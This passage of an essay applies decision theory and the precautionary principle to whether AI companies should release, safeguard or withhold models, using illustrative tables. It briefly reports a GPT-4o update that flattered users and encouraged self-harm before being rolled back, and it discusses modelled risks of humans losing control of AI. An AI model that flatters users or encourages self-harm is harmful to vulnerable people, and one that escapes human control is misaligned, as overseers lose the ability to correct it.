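This is sensible, but the company still has to estimate risk when it sets the capability threshold. In the illustrative calculation, the company could accept up to 0.005 attacks a year. It would not know whether the risk from a model with the feared capability was 20 times this limit or one five-hundredth of it. A capability threshold makes the decision more predictable and easier for outsiders to check, but it may still be set too high or too low.

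### Better models of the risk

Researchers have since tried to improve the underlying estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI presents a harder problem than the one Knight described. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with AI, and analysts cannot assign probabilities to events they have not thought of. People also tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

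Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, then produce another scenario and repeat the process. The American government's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

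The method should help people notice harms they would otherwise miss, and writing out a scenario in detail can show that it is implausible. Whether the method will produce good probabilities is less clear. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were told to assume the explosion and estimate what it would cost them. They have relevant experience because they know what buildings and medical care cost. Estimating how often someone will use an AI system to make a weapon is a different skill, and underwriters have no claims records to learn it from. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot eliminate the ambiguity.

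*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why existing models of AI risk are hard to trust. Most of these models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the connections is laborious because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. In an illustrative calculation, including a single connection between two inputs changed the recommendation from releasing the AI model to withholding it.

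The models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so many of their results may be lower bounds, which can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. Researchers cannot check the models against past catastrophes, as actuaries check flood models against past floods, because the catastrophes being modeled have not happened. They can check parts of a model, for example by running a trial to measure how much an AI system improves novices' performance at one step.

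Jackson and colleagues do not conclude that the models are useless. Two models might disagree widely about the annual damage from AI-assisted attacks but agree on which of two safeguards would prevent more of it, and that could be enough to choose a safeguard. Deciding whether a risk is below an acceptable limit requires stronger evidence, including conservative assumptions and estimates of how bad the harm could be. A developer therefore cannot show that a release is safe with a model that is only good enough to compare safeguards.

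### False precision and avoidable ignorance

A calculation with many inputs can look more reliable than a rough guess even when every input is a guess. The experts at the workshop doubted that adding detail was worthwhile with current data, and some preferred to combine several weak sources of evidence into an order-of-magnitude estimate. An analyst can also test the calculation by setting each doubtful input to its lowest and highest reasonable values. If the recommended decision changes, the analyst should report the range and the input responsible rather than only an average.

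Even an estimate made in good faith can become misleading as people repeat it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would reserve the term for an estimate about a thousand times lower. Anyone who quotes the 0.3% from the epidemic surveys should also quote the quartiles, because without them readers will probably assume the experts roughly agree.

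The opposite failure is to call a risk unquantifiable to avoid measuring it. A company that wants to launch may say that nobody can estimate the danger, so there is no reason to wait. A campaigner who wants a ban may also say that nobody can estimate the danger, to avoid counting the benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems on which scientists have not reached a consensus from those where the right practice is clear but organisations have not carried it out. A company that has skipped a standard test has the second kind of problem, so it cannot blame its ignorance on the state of the science.

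Anyone who claims that a risk is unquantifiable should therefore be able to say which quantity is missing, what study would narrow it and why nobody has done the study. Sometimes there will be a good reason, such as the experiment being too dangerous. In other cases the study may be feasible. If the company in the illustrative calculation could show that there would be at most one attempt a year, with at most a 0.001 chance of success, expected deaths would be at most 100 a year against 500 lives saved, and it could release the model on ordinary cost-benefit grounds.

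## Testing whether the harm is catastrophic and irreversible

If no feasible study would narrow the risk enough to settle the decision, the company has to consider how large the harm would be, whether anyone could repair it, and whether the company could reverse the decision that led to it. People often merge these questions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, Resnik counts irreversibility as part of what makes a threat serious. His formulation does not separate the damage from the decision that caused it.

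### Size and permanence

Some permanent harms are trivial, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, an example the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). An enormous harm can also be mostly repairable. If a faulty AI system shut down card payments across a continent for a day, the losses could run into billions, but banks would restore the service and could compensate their customers. Sunstein adds that permanence is often a matter of degree, because the practical question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect. Nobody can reverse a death, for example, but people can replant a forest at some expense.

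Irreversibility alone is too weak a test, because every death is irreversible. A chatbot's bad medical advice might kill one user, but few people would withhold every model that discusses medicine for that reason. The harm must also be catastrophic. A company has to decide how much harm counts as catastrophic, and could use the threshold of 100,000 deaths from the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic surveys.

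When a company cannot estimate the number of deaths, it can ask whether anything would stop the harm from spreading. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) confine the principle to harm that could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, such as human extinction. They leave local harm to ordinary risk management. In their view, cost-benefit analysis works for a modest number of nuclear plants, because accidents are mostly local and well studied. They think it fails for genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond control. By the same test, a contagious pathogen is more worrying than an equally lethal poison, which harms only the people directly exposed to it.

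### Whether the developer can take the decision back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month, and no reliable method exists for stopping them from running or sharing their copies.

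Publishing weights is therefore irreversible even if no harm ever follows. This isn't an objection in itself, since publishing a textbook is irreversible too, but the developer can no longer respond to later discoveries. New tools and methods of attack can make an unchanged model more dangerous after its release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want companies to update their safeguards when this happens. A company can do so while it hosts the model, but it has to foresee the problem before it publishes the weights.

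According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tried to foresee some of these problems by training private versions of gpt-oss-120b to simulate what an attacker might do with it, then testing how dangerous those versions were. Similarly, American environmental law requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in public projects, and courts insist that they do so before making the commitment.

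Hosted access is easier to withdraw than released model weights, but withdrawing it does not undo harm that the model has already enabled. If a user has saved working instructions for making a toxin, closing the account does not delete them. Withdrawing access therefore helps more against an attacker who needs the model's assistance for months than against one who needs a single good answer.

### The value of keeping an option open

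Sunstein points out that every choice is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. Likewise, a company that withholds a model for a month can't later give users access for that month. "Irreversible" needs a narrower meaning to be useful, and Sunstein offers two.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. The authorities can change their minds later only if they preserve the forest. While they do not know what the forest is worth, they should be willing to pay something to keep both possibilities open. The value of this flexibility is called option value. Fisher later said that the reversible choice has option value when the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to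 reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

In an invented example, a company can either publish a model's weights now or host the model for a year while researchers find out whether attackers could turn it into something dangerous. If the model is safe, publishing it now would save 100 more lives than hosting it would, and publishing it in a year would save 90 more. If the model is dangerous, publishing it would kill 1,000 people. The company thinks there is a 5% chance it is dangerous.

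| Choice | Expected lives saved, compared with hosting |
|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 |
| Publish now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 |
| Wait a year and publish only if the model is safe | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 |

Waiting saves 40.5 more lives than publishing now. A company that considered only publishing now or never publishing would publish now, because that is the better of the two. Waiting is better than publishing now whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%, so the company does not need to trust its 5% estimate.

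The delay is worthwhile only if the company learns something during it. If the company learned nothing in the year and published anyway, its expected gain would fall from 45 lives to 35.5. Some information comes only from use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, finds that a business expecting better technology soon can sensibly put off a full commitment, but that what it learns by using AI can outweigh the benefit of waiting. A developer may similarly learn more by giving a small group of users access to a model than by withholding it from everyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes opening access gradually so that developers and defenders can monitor uptake at each step.

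Sunstein's other meaning of "irreversible" comes from environmental ethics. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they mean that it was unique and no amount of money could replace it. Permanent loss of human control over AI would presumably be a loss of this kind. Sunstein does not think this settles how much precaution to take, but it is a reason to be wary of measuring such a loss on the same scale as lost revenue.

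Sunstein separates irreversible harm from catastrophic harm. When regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends spending now to preserve the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, it recommends special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for these precautions: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the burdens come now and the benefits much later, and the probabilities may be unknown. An AI company that hosts a model keeps the option of restricting it later, but this may be too weak a precaution if a single answer could lead to a catastrophe.

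### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues have a more radical argument, which is that society should refuse even a small risk of ruin. They compare ruin to a gambler losing his entire fortune. He cannot return to the game, however well he would have played afterwards. Anyone who takes a small risk of ruin and survives will probably find it reasonable to take the same risk again, and the risks accumulate. If each exposure has a probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore

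1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Taking a 0.1% risk of ruin 100 times gives a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of ruin. Taking it 1,000 times raises the chance to about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts for all future time, so no finite benefit could outweigh it. Manson's objection applies here, since a precaution might also end in ruin. They reply that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That reply helps with everyday activities, but there is no comparable record for either releasing or withholding advanced AI.

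The formula assumes that the exposures are repeated and independent and that p does not fall, but it does not require infinite harm. The comparison with the gambler also assumes that nobody can recover from the loss. These assumptions hold to different degrees for successive AI releases.

AI releases are repeated, so their risks accumulate. A company planning five releases with a 0.1% risk each would face a total risk of about 0.5%, which may seem tolerable, but 100 such releases worldwide would carry a total risk of about 9.5%. A release adds little risk, though, if equally capable models are already available. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes judging releases by this added, or marginal, risk, but warns that small increases can add up.

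The timing of the risk also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, and distinguishes the risk of creating a more capable system from the risk of having a system in use. The risk from use accumulates, so 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. A company can avoid both risks only by not training the model. If it trains the model and then withholds it from the public, it reduces the risk from use but has already taken the risk of creating it.

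The risks are probably not independent, because successive models share training methods and safeguards. If the 0.1% mainly reflects uncertainty about something all the models share, the risks overlap. In the extreme case, where either all 100 releases would cause ruin or none would, the total risk is still 0.1%. A run of harmless releases would then be quite reassuring. If the risks are independent, such a run is much less reassuring, and Taleb and colleagues call the mistake of relying on it the Russian roulette fallacy. Ruling out a 0.1% risk per release with 95% confidence would then take about 3,000 releases without ruin.

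The assumption about p makes the most difference. If p starts at 0.1% and falls by 5% with each release, the total risk never rises much above 2%, however many releases there are. If p instead grows by 5% each time, the total risk after 100 releases is about 93%. Either change is possible, because models are becoming more capable while developers learn more about safety. In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the proposed limit allows if safety research provided no protection. Researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times to meet the limit. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research can do this, and the scenario relies on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

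Humanity could not recover from extinction, and might not recover from a permanent loss of control. After an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the deaths would be permanent, but the survivors could restrict the models responsible and prepare for the next outbreak. The formula still gives the chance of at least one such epidemic, but some benefits might still justify the risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that other industries became safer by learning from accidents, which may be impossible when the harm is irreversible or global.

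The ruin argument is therefore a good reason to add up the risk over many releases, but not to treat each release as if it would be fatal. Regulators are better placed than any one company to add up that risk.

### Irreversible costs of withholding

Withholding a model can also cause permanent harm. Sunstein observes that every option may involve irreversible losses, and he uses this point to argue that the precautionary principle can forbid them all. For example, cutting fossil fuel use to slow climate change may lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which have their own irreversible risks.

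Taleb and colleagues say that using the risk of famine to defend genetically modified crops is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They also argue that golden rice, which scientists modified to combat vitamin A deficiency, has alternatives, such as adding the vitamin to ordinary food. This reply is reasonable if people actually get the alternative, but those who don't may suffer permanent harm while they wait.

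The company in the earlier calculation expected its model to save 500 lives a year. Withholding the model for two years would therefore lead to 1,000 deaths that it could have prevented, and releasing it later would not reverse them. Nobody will be able to identify these people, which makes their deaths easier to ignore than deaths in an attack. But the company can end the delay at any time, and 1,000 deaths are far fewer than the 100,000 it fears from a successful attack. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely the attack is.

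A company may also lose its lead to a less careful developer. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein describes precaution as accepting a loss to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. One AI company cannot do this alone, because its rivals continue working. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer stopped improving its models. If the rival then set the industry's standards, the first company might never regain its influence. But that estimate assumes a halt in development, and a company that withholds a model from the public while continuing its research may keep its technical lead, though it loses revenue and user feedback.

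### Sorting decisions by reversibility

The grid below leaves out the size of the harm, which the company has to judge separately. The case for withholding is strongest when the harm is catastrophic and neither the harm nor the decision can be reversed.

| | Reversible decision | Irreversible decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Repairable harm** | A company hosts a model that gives bad tax advice. It can withdraw the model and compensate users. | A company publishes the weights of a model that scammers use to steal small sums. It cannot recall the copies, but banks can refund the victims. |
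| **Permanent harm** | A company hosts a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or withholds one that would help researchers find a cure. It can change its policy, but it cannot bring back the people who have died. | A company publishes the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens. It cannot bring back the dead, and other attackers can go on using the copies. |

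## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are missing

A company may fear a harm that is plausible, catastrophic and irreversible, but have estimates of its probability that span four orders of magnitude, as in the earlier example. The company must still choose whether to release the model, release it with safeguards or withhold it.

People who lack probabilities often fall back on habit. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulating under uncertainty, recalls three habits that the economist John Maynard Keynes described: assuming that the future will resemble the present, trusting that current opinion already reflects what is coming, and copying everyone else. A company relies on similar habits when it justifies a release by arguing that its last model caused no disaster, or that its competitors have already released something similar. Keynes thought these habits were prone to fail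 when people know very little about the future. An explicit decision rule at least lets others see what the company is assuming.

### Three rules and an illustrative table

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. A company using it only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst.

Minimax regret also works without probabilities. The regret of an outcome is how far it falls short of the best result the company could have had in the same circumstances. The company finds the greatest regret each option could cause and picks the option for which this is smallest. Because regret is a difference between outcomes, the company must say how much better or worse each outcome is, not just rank them.

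A company that has a range of probabilities can calculate each option's expected value at each point in the range and check whether the same option is always best.

The figures below are illustrative, in arbitrary units.

| Option | Threat is unreal | Threat is real | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 9 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
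| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Withholding is best under both maximin and minimax regret. Under expected value, the best option depends on p, the probability that the threat is real. Release is worth 10 − 1,010p, release with safeguards is worth 9 − 109p, and withholding is worth 0. Release is best if p is below 1/901 (about 0.11%), release with safeguards is best between 1/901 and 9/109 (about 8.3%), and withholding is best above 9/109. If a company can only say that p is between 0.001% and 10%, any of the three options could be best.

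As in the earlier calculation, averaging would make the answer depend on an arbitrary choice. If the company treated the threat as equally likely to be real or unreal, p would be 50% and withholding would be best. If it instead gave equal weight to twelve ways for the threat to be unreal and one way for it to be real, p would be 1/13, or about 7.7%, and safeguards would be best.

Maximin and minimax regret agree in the table only because the benefits are small. If release were worth 150 when the threat is not real, and release with safeguards were worth 149, the greatest regret from withholding would rise to 150. Minimax regret would then favour release with safeguards, whose greatest regret would still be 100. Maximin would still favour withholding, however large the benefits became.

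Advocates of precaution disagree about which of these rules is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Hansson's in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might fail, or might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway. The chemical would also harm animals that drink from the lake. Losing the lake counts as −12 and harming the animals as −5. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Minimax regret favors treatment, because the greatest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

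### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin is a poor rule for some decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That choice would be absurd if the 15 were 99% likely.

The philosopher John Rawls therefore treated maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Gardiner based his version of the precautionary principle on Rawls's three conditions:

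- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the alternatives have outcomes that they can hardly accept.

Gardiner also requires the outcomes to be realistic, which a company will already have checked when it tested whether the harm was plausible. In his example, a person who chooses the first option either gets $100 or is shot, and a person who chooses the second gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take the second, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

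An AI company that fears a mass-casualty attack but has no usable estimate of its likelihood meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Gardiner thinks climate policy meets it because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. *‘We simply do not know’* argues that the necessary cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty, so it is unreasonable to care little about the cost. It adds that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The company in the earlier calculation expected its model to save 500 lives a year, a gain nobody should be indifferent to. The condition is easier to meet for a narrow capability that few people need for legitimate work.

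According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this reading, a large benefit would not rule out maximin. This is a defensible view of human extinction, but it is hard to apply to an attack that kills 100,000 people when the benefit is also measured in lives.

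Critics say that Gardiner's conditions make the rule trivial, since people would pay a dollar to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe even without it. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds that several rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it in such easy cases. Gardiner's principle therefore gives little guidance about which rule to follow once the conditions no longer hold. The illustrative table supports Steel's point, since minimax regret leads to the same choice as maximin until the benefits grow.

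The conditions are still useful because they give a company and its critics specific questions to argue about. If they disagree about withholding a model, they can ask what its users would lose and whether those users could get the same help elsewhere. People can get these judgements wrong. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops suited maximin, and the social theorist Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. *‘We simply do not know’* describes both examples as now badly out of date.

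### Adding a less careful rival

In the first table, withholding guarantees that nothing terrible happens. That may be false if another developer is about to release the same capability without safeguards. Suppose safeguarded access would help defenders prepare and so slightly reduce the damage from that release.

| Option | Threat is unreal | Threat is real | Threat is real and a rival releases unprotected | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
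|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 9 | −100 | −950 | −950 | 100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 50 |

Maximin now favours safeguards, because −950 is the least bad of the worst outcomes. Minimax regret still favours withholding. If the rival goes ahead, the company that withheld its model has a regret of only 50, the units of damage it could have prevented. The company that released with safeguards could have a regret of 100 if there is no such rival.

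With the new column, one of Gardiner's conditions also fails. His argument requires an option whose worst outcome is acceptable, and now every option's worst outcome is a catastrophe. A company in this position can follow maximin and choose safeguards, but it cannot cite Gardiner in support.

Expected value is more informative here. Let q be the probability of the third column, with p still the probability of the second. Safeguards are better than withholding whenever

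109p < 9 + 41q.

If q is at least 5%, this holds for every value of p up to 10%. Unprotected release is never best once q is above about 2%. A company that could show the rival was a serious prospect would therefore have a case for safeguards across its whole range for p, even though it could not narrow that range.

In this argument, the rival goes ahead with its release whether or not the model is withheld. Safeguarded access does better than withholding only because it helps defenders. If it did not, all three options would score −1,000 in the third column, and maximin would not favour any of them. The possibility of a rival release also has to pass the same plausibility test as the original threat.

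### Whether the principle forbids every option

Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including both releasing a model and withholding it. Steel calls this one half of a dilemma. The other half is that weak versions of the principle are trivial, because nobody demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

Steel finds several common replies inadequate. Requiring a minimum level of evidence does not help when the evidence that the precaution causes harm also meets that minimum. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests that each use of the principle concerns one salient danger. When surgeons give patients antibiotics as a precaution, for example, the salient danger is infection, not the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel answers that there is no good reason to leave out a plausible and significant harm.

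Other defenders appeal to the moral difference between acts and omissions, but imposing a regulation is itself an action, so the harm it does would count against it. This argument is stronger for a company that declines to offer a new product.

Steel's own answer is proportionality, which has two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. One may adjust how much evidence a version requires and how severe the harm must be, but must apply the same standard to the activity and the precaution.

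Suppose a company adopts the rule "do not take a step if there is scientific evidence that it could kill 100,000 people", and it has such evidence about releasing a model. If it has only speculation about deaths from withholding the model, withholding is consistent with the rule. If it has equally good evidence that withholding could cause as many deaths, the rule forbids both options and so cannot justify either. The company could then try a version of the rule that requires stronger evidence, and see whether only one of the dangers meets the new standard.

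In the first table, safeguards lose 1 unit of benefit, while withholding loses 10. Safeguards are therefore the more efficient option, provided they pass the consistency test, which depends on the threshold for catastrophe. If an outcome of −100 counts as catastrophic, the principle forbids safeguarded release as well, leaving only withholding. Otherwise, the company should release with safeguards.

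Steel's requirements answer the objection that the principle must contradict itself, but they do not settle every case. Whatever standard the company adopts, two dangers may be equally serious and equally well supported by evidence. The company must then compare them another way, probably by asking which precaution would leave more chances to correct a mistake.

### Whether the principle is incoherent

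In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson objected that the precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable rules of choice. His result does not depend on precautions having dangers of their own. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of the stronger of Peterson's two theorems:

- **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, and neither chance is negligible, people should prefer the safer option.
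- **Trade-offs.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for this.
- **Dominance.** People do not prefer an option if another is at least as good whatever happens.
- **Complete ranking.** People can rank all the options consistently from best to worst.

Peterson proved that these four premises cannot all be true. He kept three of them and rejected the precautionary principle as a rule for choosing between actions, though he thought it might still guide what people believe.

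One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections is that the theorem assumes decision-makers can list the possible outcomes. Many people think precaution matters most when decision-makers cannot do this. When manufacturers first sold chlorofluorocarbons, for example, the list of dangers did not include damage to the ozone layer.

He also rejects the trade-off premise. Peterson himself describes the principle as based on the idea that people should avoid some outcomes even when the potential benefits of accepting the risk are enormous. Someone who believes this will not agree that changes in the chances of ordinary outcomes can make up for a change in the chance of a fatal one. The contradiction is unsurprising because Peterson combined the principle with a premise its supporters already deny.

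Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's version of precaution counts only the most likely way for each option to end in disaster. In his example, a team must repair a leaking nuclear plant by one of two methods. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that one method kills the team in only one situation, which has a 20% chance of occurring, and the other kills it in any of five situations, each with a chance of about 10%. Peterson's version favours the second method because 10% is less than 20%, but no advocate of precaution would accept that choice, since the second method kills the team about half the time.

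*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) proves versions of both of Peterson's theorems from weaker assumptions. Decision-makers no longer have to rank their options or know which of any two events is more likely. They only have to say which options in any given set are acceptable. They may find two options acceptable because they cannot compare them, rather than because they consider them equally good.

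Stewart's first theorem concerns a principle that rules out neither of two options if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. For example, one option might have a 9% chance of killing 100,000 people and a 1% chance of causing human extinction, while the other has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people and a 9% chance of causing extinction. Both have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the principle allows either. But all else being equal, people should make the worse outcome less likely, so only the first option is acceptable. This contradiction is easy to escape, because Stewart notes that supporters of precaution might not accept the clause about equal chances and could take other considerations into account in such cases.

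The second theorem is harder to avoid. It drops the premises of dominance and a complete ranking, and replaces the trade-off premise with the much weaker premise that the more dangerous option is acceptable in at least one pair. In one example of such a pair, both options can lead to the same three outcomes.

| Option | Catastrophe | Modest benefit | Great benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 98% | 1% |
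| Bold | 2% | 1% | 97% |

If doubling the chance counts as "sufficiently more likely", the precautionary principle rules out the bold option. Anyone who thinks the bold option is acceptable for even one pairing of a catastrophe with a great benefit must reject this form of the principle.

Stewart concludes that appealing to incommensurable values is not enough to defend the principle, because his theorem does not assume that people can compare the outcomes. The theorem also does not require the exact balancing of gains and losses that Steel had criticised as arbitrary in Peterson's version. Stewart's formal version of precaution avoids the problem with the leaking plant, because it counts together all the situations in which the team dies. On unknown outcomes, he accepts that the list of possible outcomes may be vague and provisional, but doubts that the principle has any interesting application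 without one. His doubt seems right for withholding, since a company that cannot describe a danger at all has no reason to withhold one model instead of another.

Supporters of the principle can still deny that any pair of the kind Stewart describes exists, but they would then be claiming that no benefit could make up for a sufficiently larger chance of the same catastrophe. That claim is credible if the catastrophe is extinction, and much less credible if it is an epidemic from which society would recover. The theorem therefore rules out combining an absolute priority on avoiding catastrophe with a willingness to make trade-offs. It does not rule out maximin, which someone can adopt by refusing all trade-offs, or a principle under which someone makes trade-offs and then takes precautions.

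### Combining trade-offs with precaution

Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. The decision-maker first rules out every option that would not be best at any probability in the range, then chooses the remaining option with the highest minimum expected value across that range, a rule called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). When the range includes every probability, Γ-maximin gives the same result as maximin, and when the range shrinks to a single figure, it becomes ordinary expected-value maximization.

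In the first illustrative table, each of the three options is best somewhere in the range from 0.001% to 10%, so the first step rules out none of them. If new evidence lowered the top of the range to 5%, withholding would no longer be best anywhere in it and would be ruled out.

| Option | Lowest expected value, p up to 10% | Lowest expected value, p up to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Release | −91 | −40.5 |
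| Release with safeguards | −1.9 | 3.55 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 (already removed) |

The company would therefore withhold the model under the wider range and release it with safeguards under the narrower one. Plain maximin would favour withholding in both cases because it doesn't use the new evidence. This is a strong reason for a company that intends to keep testing to prefer Stewart's rule.

Under this rule, the decision depends heavily on the top of the range. Anyone who can raise that figure from 8% to 9% can change the decision, and the evidence for such figures is usually poor. Some decision theorists also think the first step removes too few options, and with the wider range here it removes none.

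The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order. They propose avoiding catastrophe first, then maximising expected utility among the remaining options. A company following this rule would withhold the model in the first table with either range. Stewart thinks that committed supporters of precaution may prefer this order, and that people used to cost-benefit analysis will probably prefer his. Others may object to both orders because they think a vast improvement in either safety or benefit should justify some loss of the other.

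Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a way to make such exchanges when probabilities are available. In ordinary expected value, each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Buchak allows people to give worse outcomes more weight than this and better outcomes less. For example, they might multiply the advantage of the better outcome by the square of its probability. In the first table, release with safeguards would then be worth

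−100 + 109(1 − p)²,

and the company would withhold the model if p were above about 4.2%, instead of 8.3%. It would choose safeguards over unprotected release above about 0.06%, instead of 0.11%. Large benefits could still justify some risk, unlike under maximin.

Buchak thinks individuals may reasonably differ about how cautious to be with their own lives. She argues that when people choose for others whose attitude to risk they do not know, they should presume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. Her argument applies fairly directly to a company whose model could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

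However, Buchak's rule does not replace the missing probabilities. The thresholds have moved but still lie between 0.001% and 10%, so that range still supports all three options. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. People may decide pessimistically because they cannot assign sharp probabilities, or they may give worse outcomes more weight even when they can. A company that withholds a model should say which reason it has, because better estimates would remove only the first.

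### Whether precaution is a single rule

Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, rejects Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution and denies that any one rule could capture it. She describes several precautionary practices from navigation that, taken together, she thinks fit people's intuitions better. Each practice suits a different stage of a dilemma, from its beginning to its final resolution, and they cannot be ranked by strength.

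Steel objects to a similar proposal that there are many precautionary principles for different circumstances. Either the principles have something substantial in common, so there is some unity after all, or "precautionary" is an empty label and a treaty that requires governments to follow the precautionary principle requires nothing in particular. This is a serious problem for treaties, but it matters less to a company, which can write down the rules it will follow without claiming that they have anything substantial in common.

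Thalos's view shows that precaution involves more than maximin, not that maximin is wrong where Gardiner's conditions hold. A company could reasonably delay a release while it runs tests, use maximin for a narrow capability that few people need, and use Stewart's rule for a model with large benefits, but it would have to explain why each rule suited the decision. When the table includes a careless rival, maximin favours safeguards and minimax regret favours withholding, so a company that could choose its rule after seeing these results could justify whichever option it already preferred.

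## Choosing between safeguards and withholding, and deciding what to withhold

A company that follows Steel's efficiency requirement will prefer safeguards to withholding if the safeguards give enough protection, since they usually have fewer downsides. It therefore needs to know how well its safeguards withstand someone determined to defeat them. If they are inadequate, the company can still withhold the capability in several ways, most of which leave some people able to use the model.

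### Whether safeguards are enough

A company that knows how often its safeguards fail may be able to decide whether to release a model even if it doesn't know the underlying risk. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the expected number of successful attacks was between 0.00001 and 0.1 a year, and the company could accept up to 0.005. Safeguards that stopped more than 95% of these attacks would bring the whole range below that limit. The company could then release the model without knowing where in the range the true figure lay.

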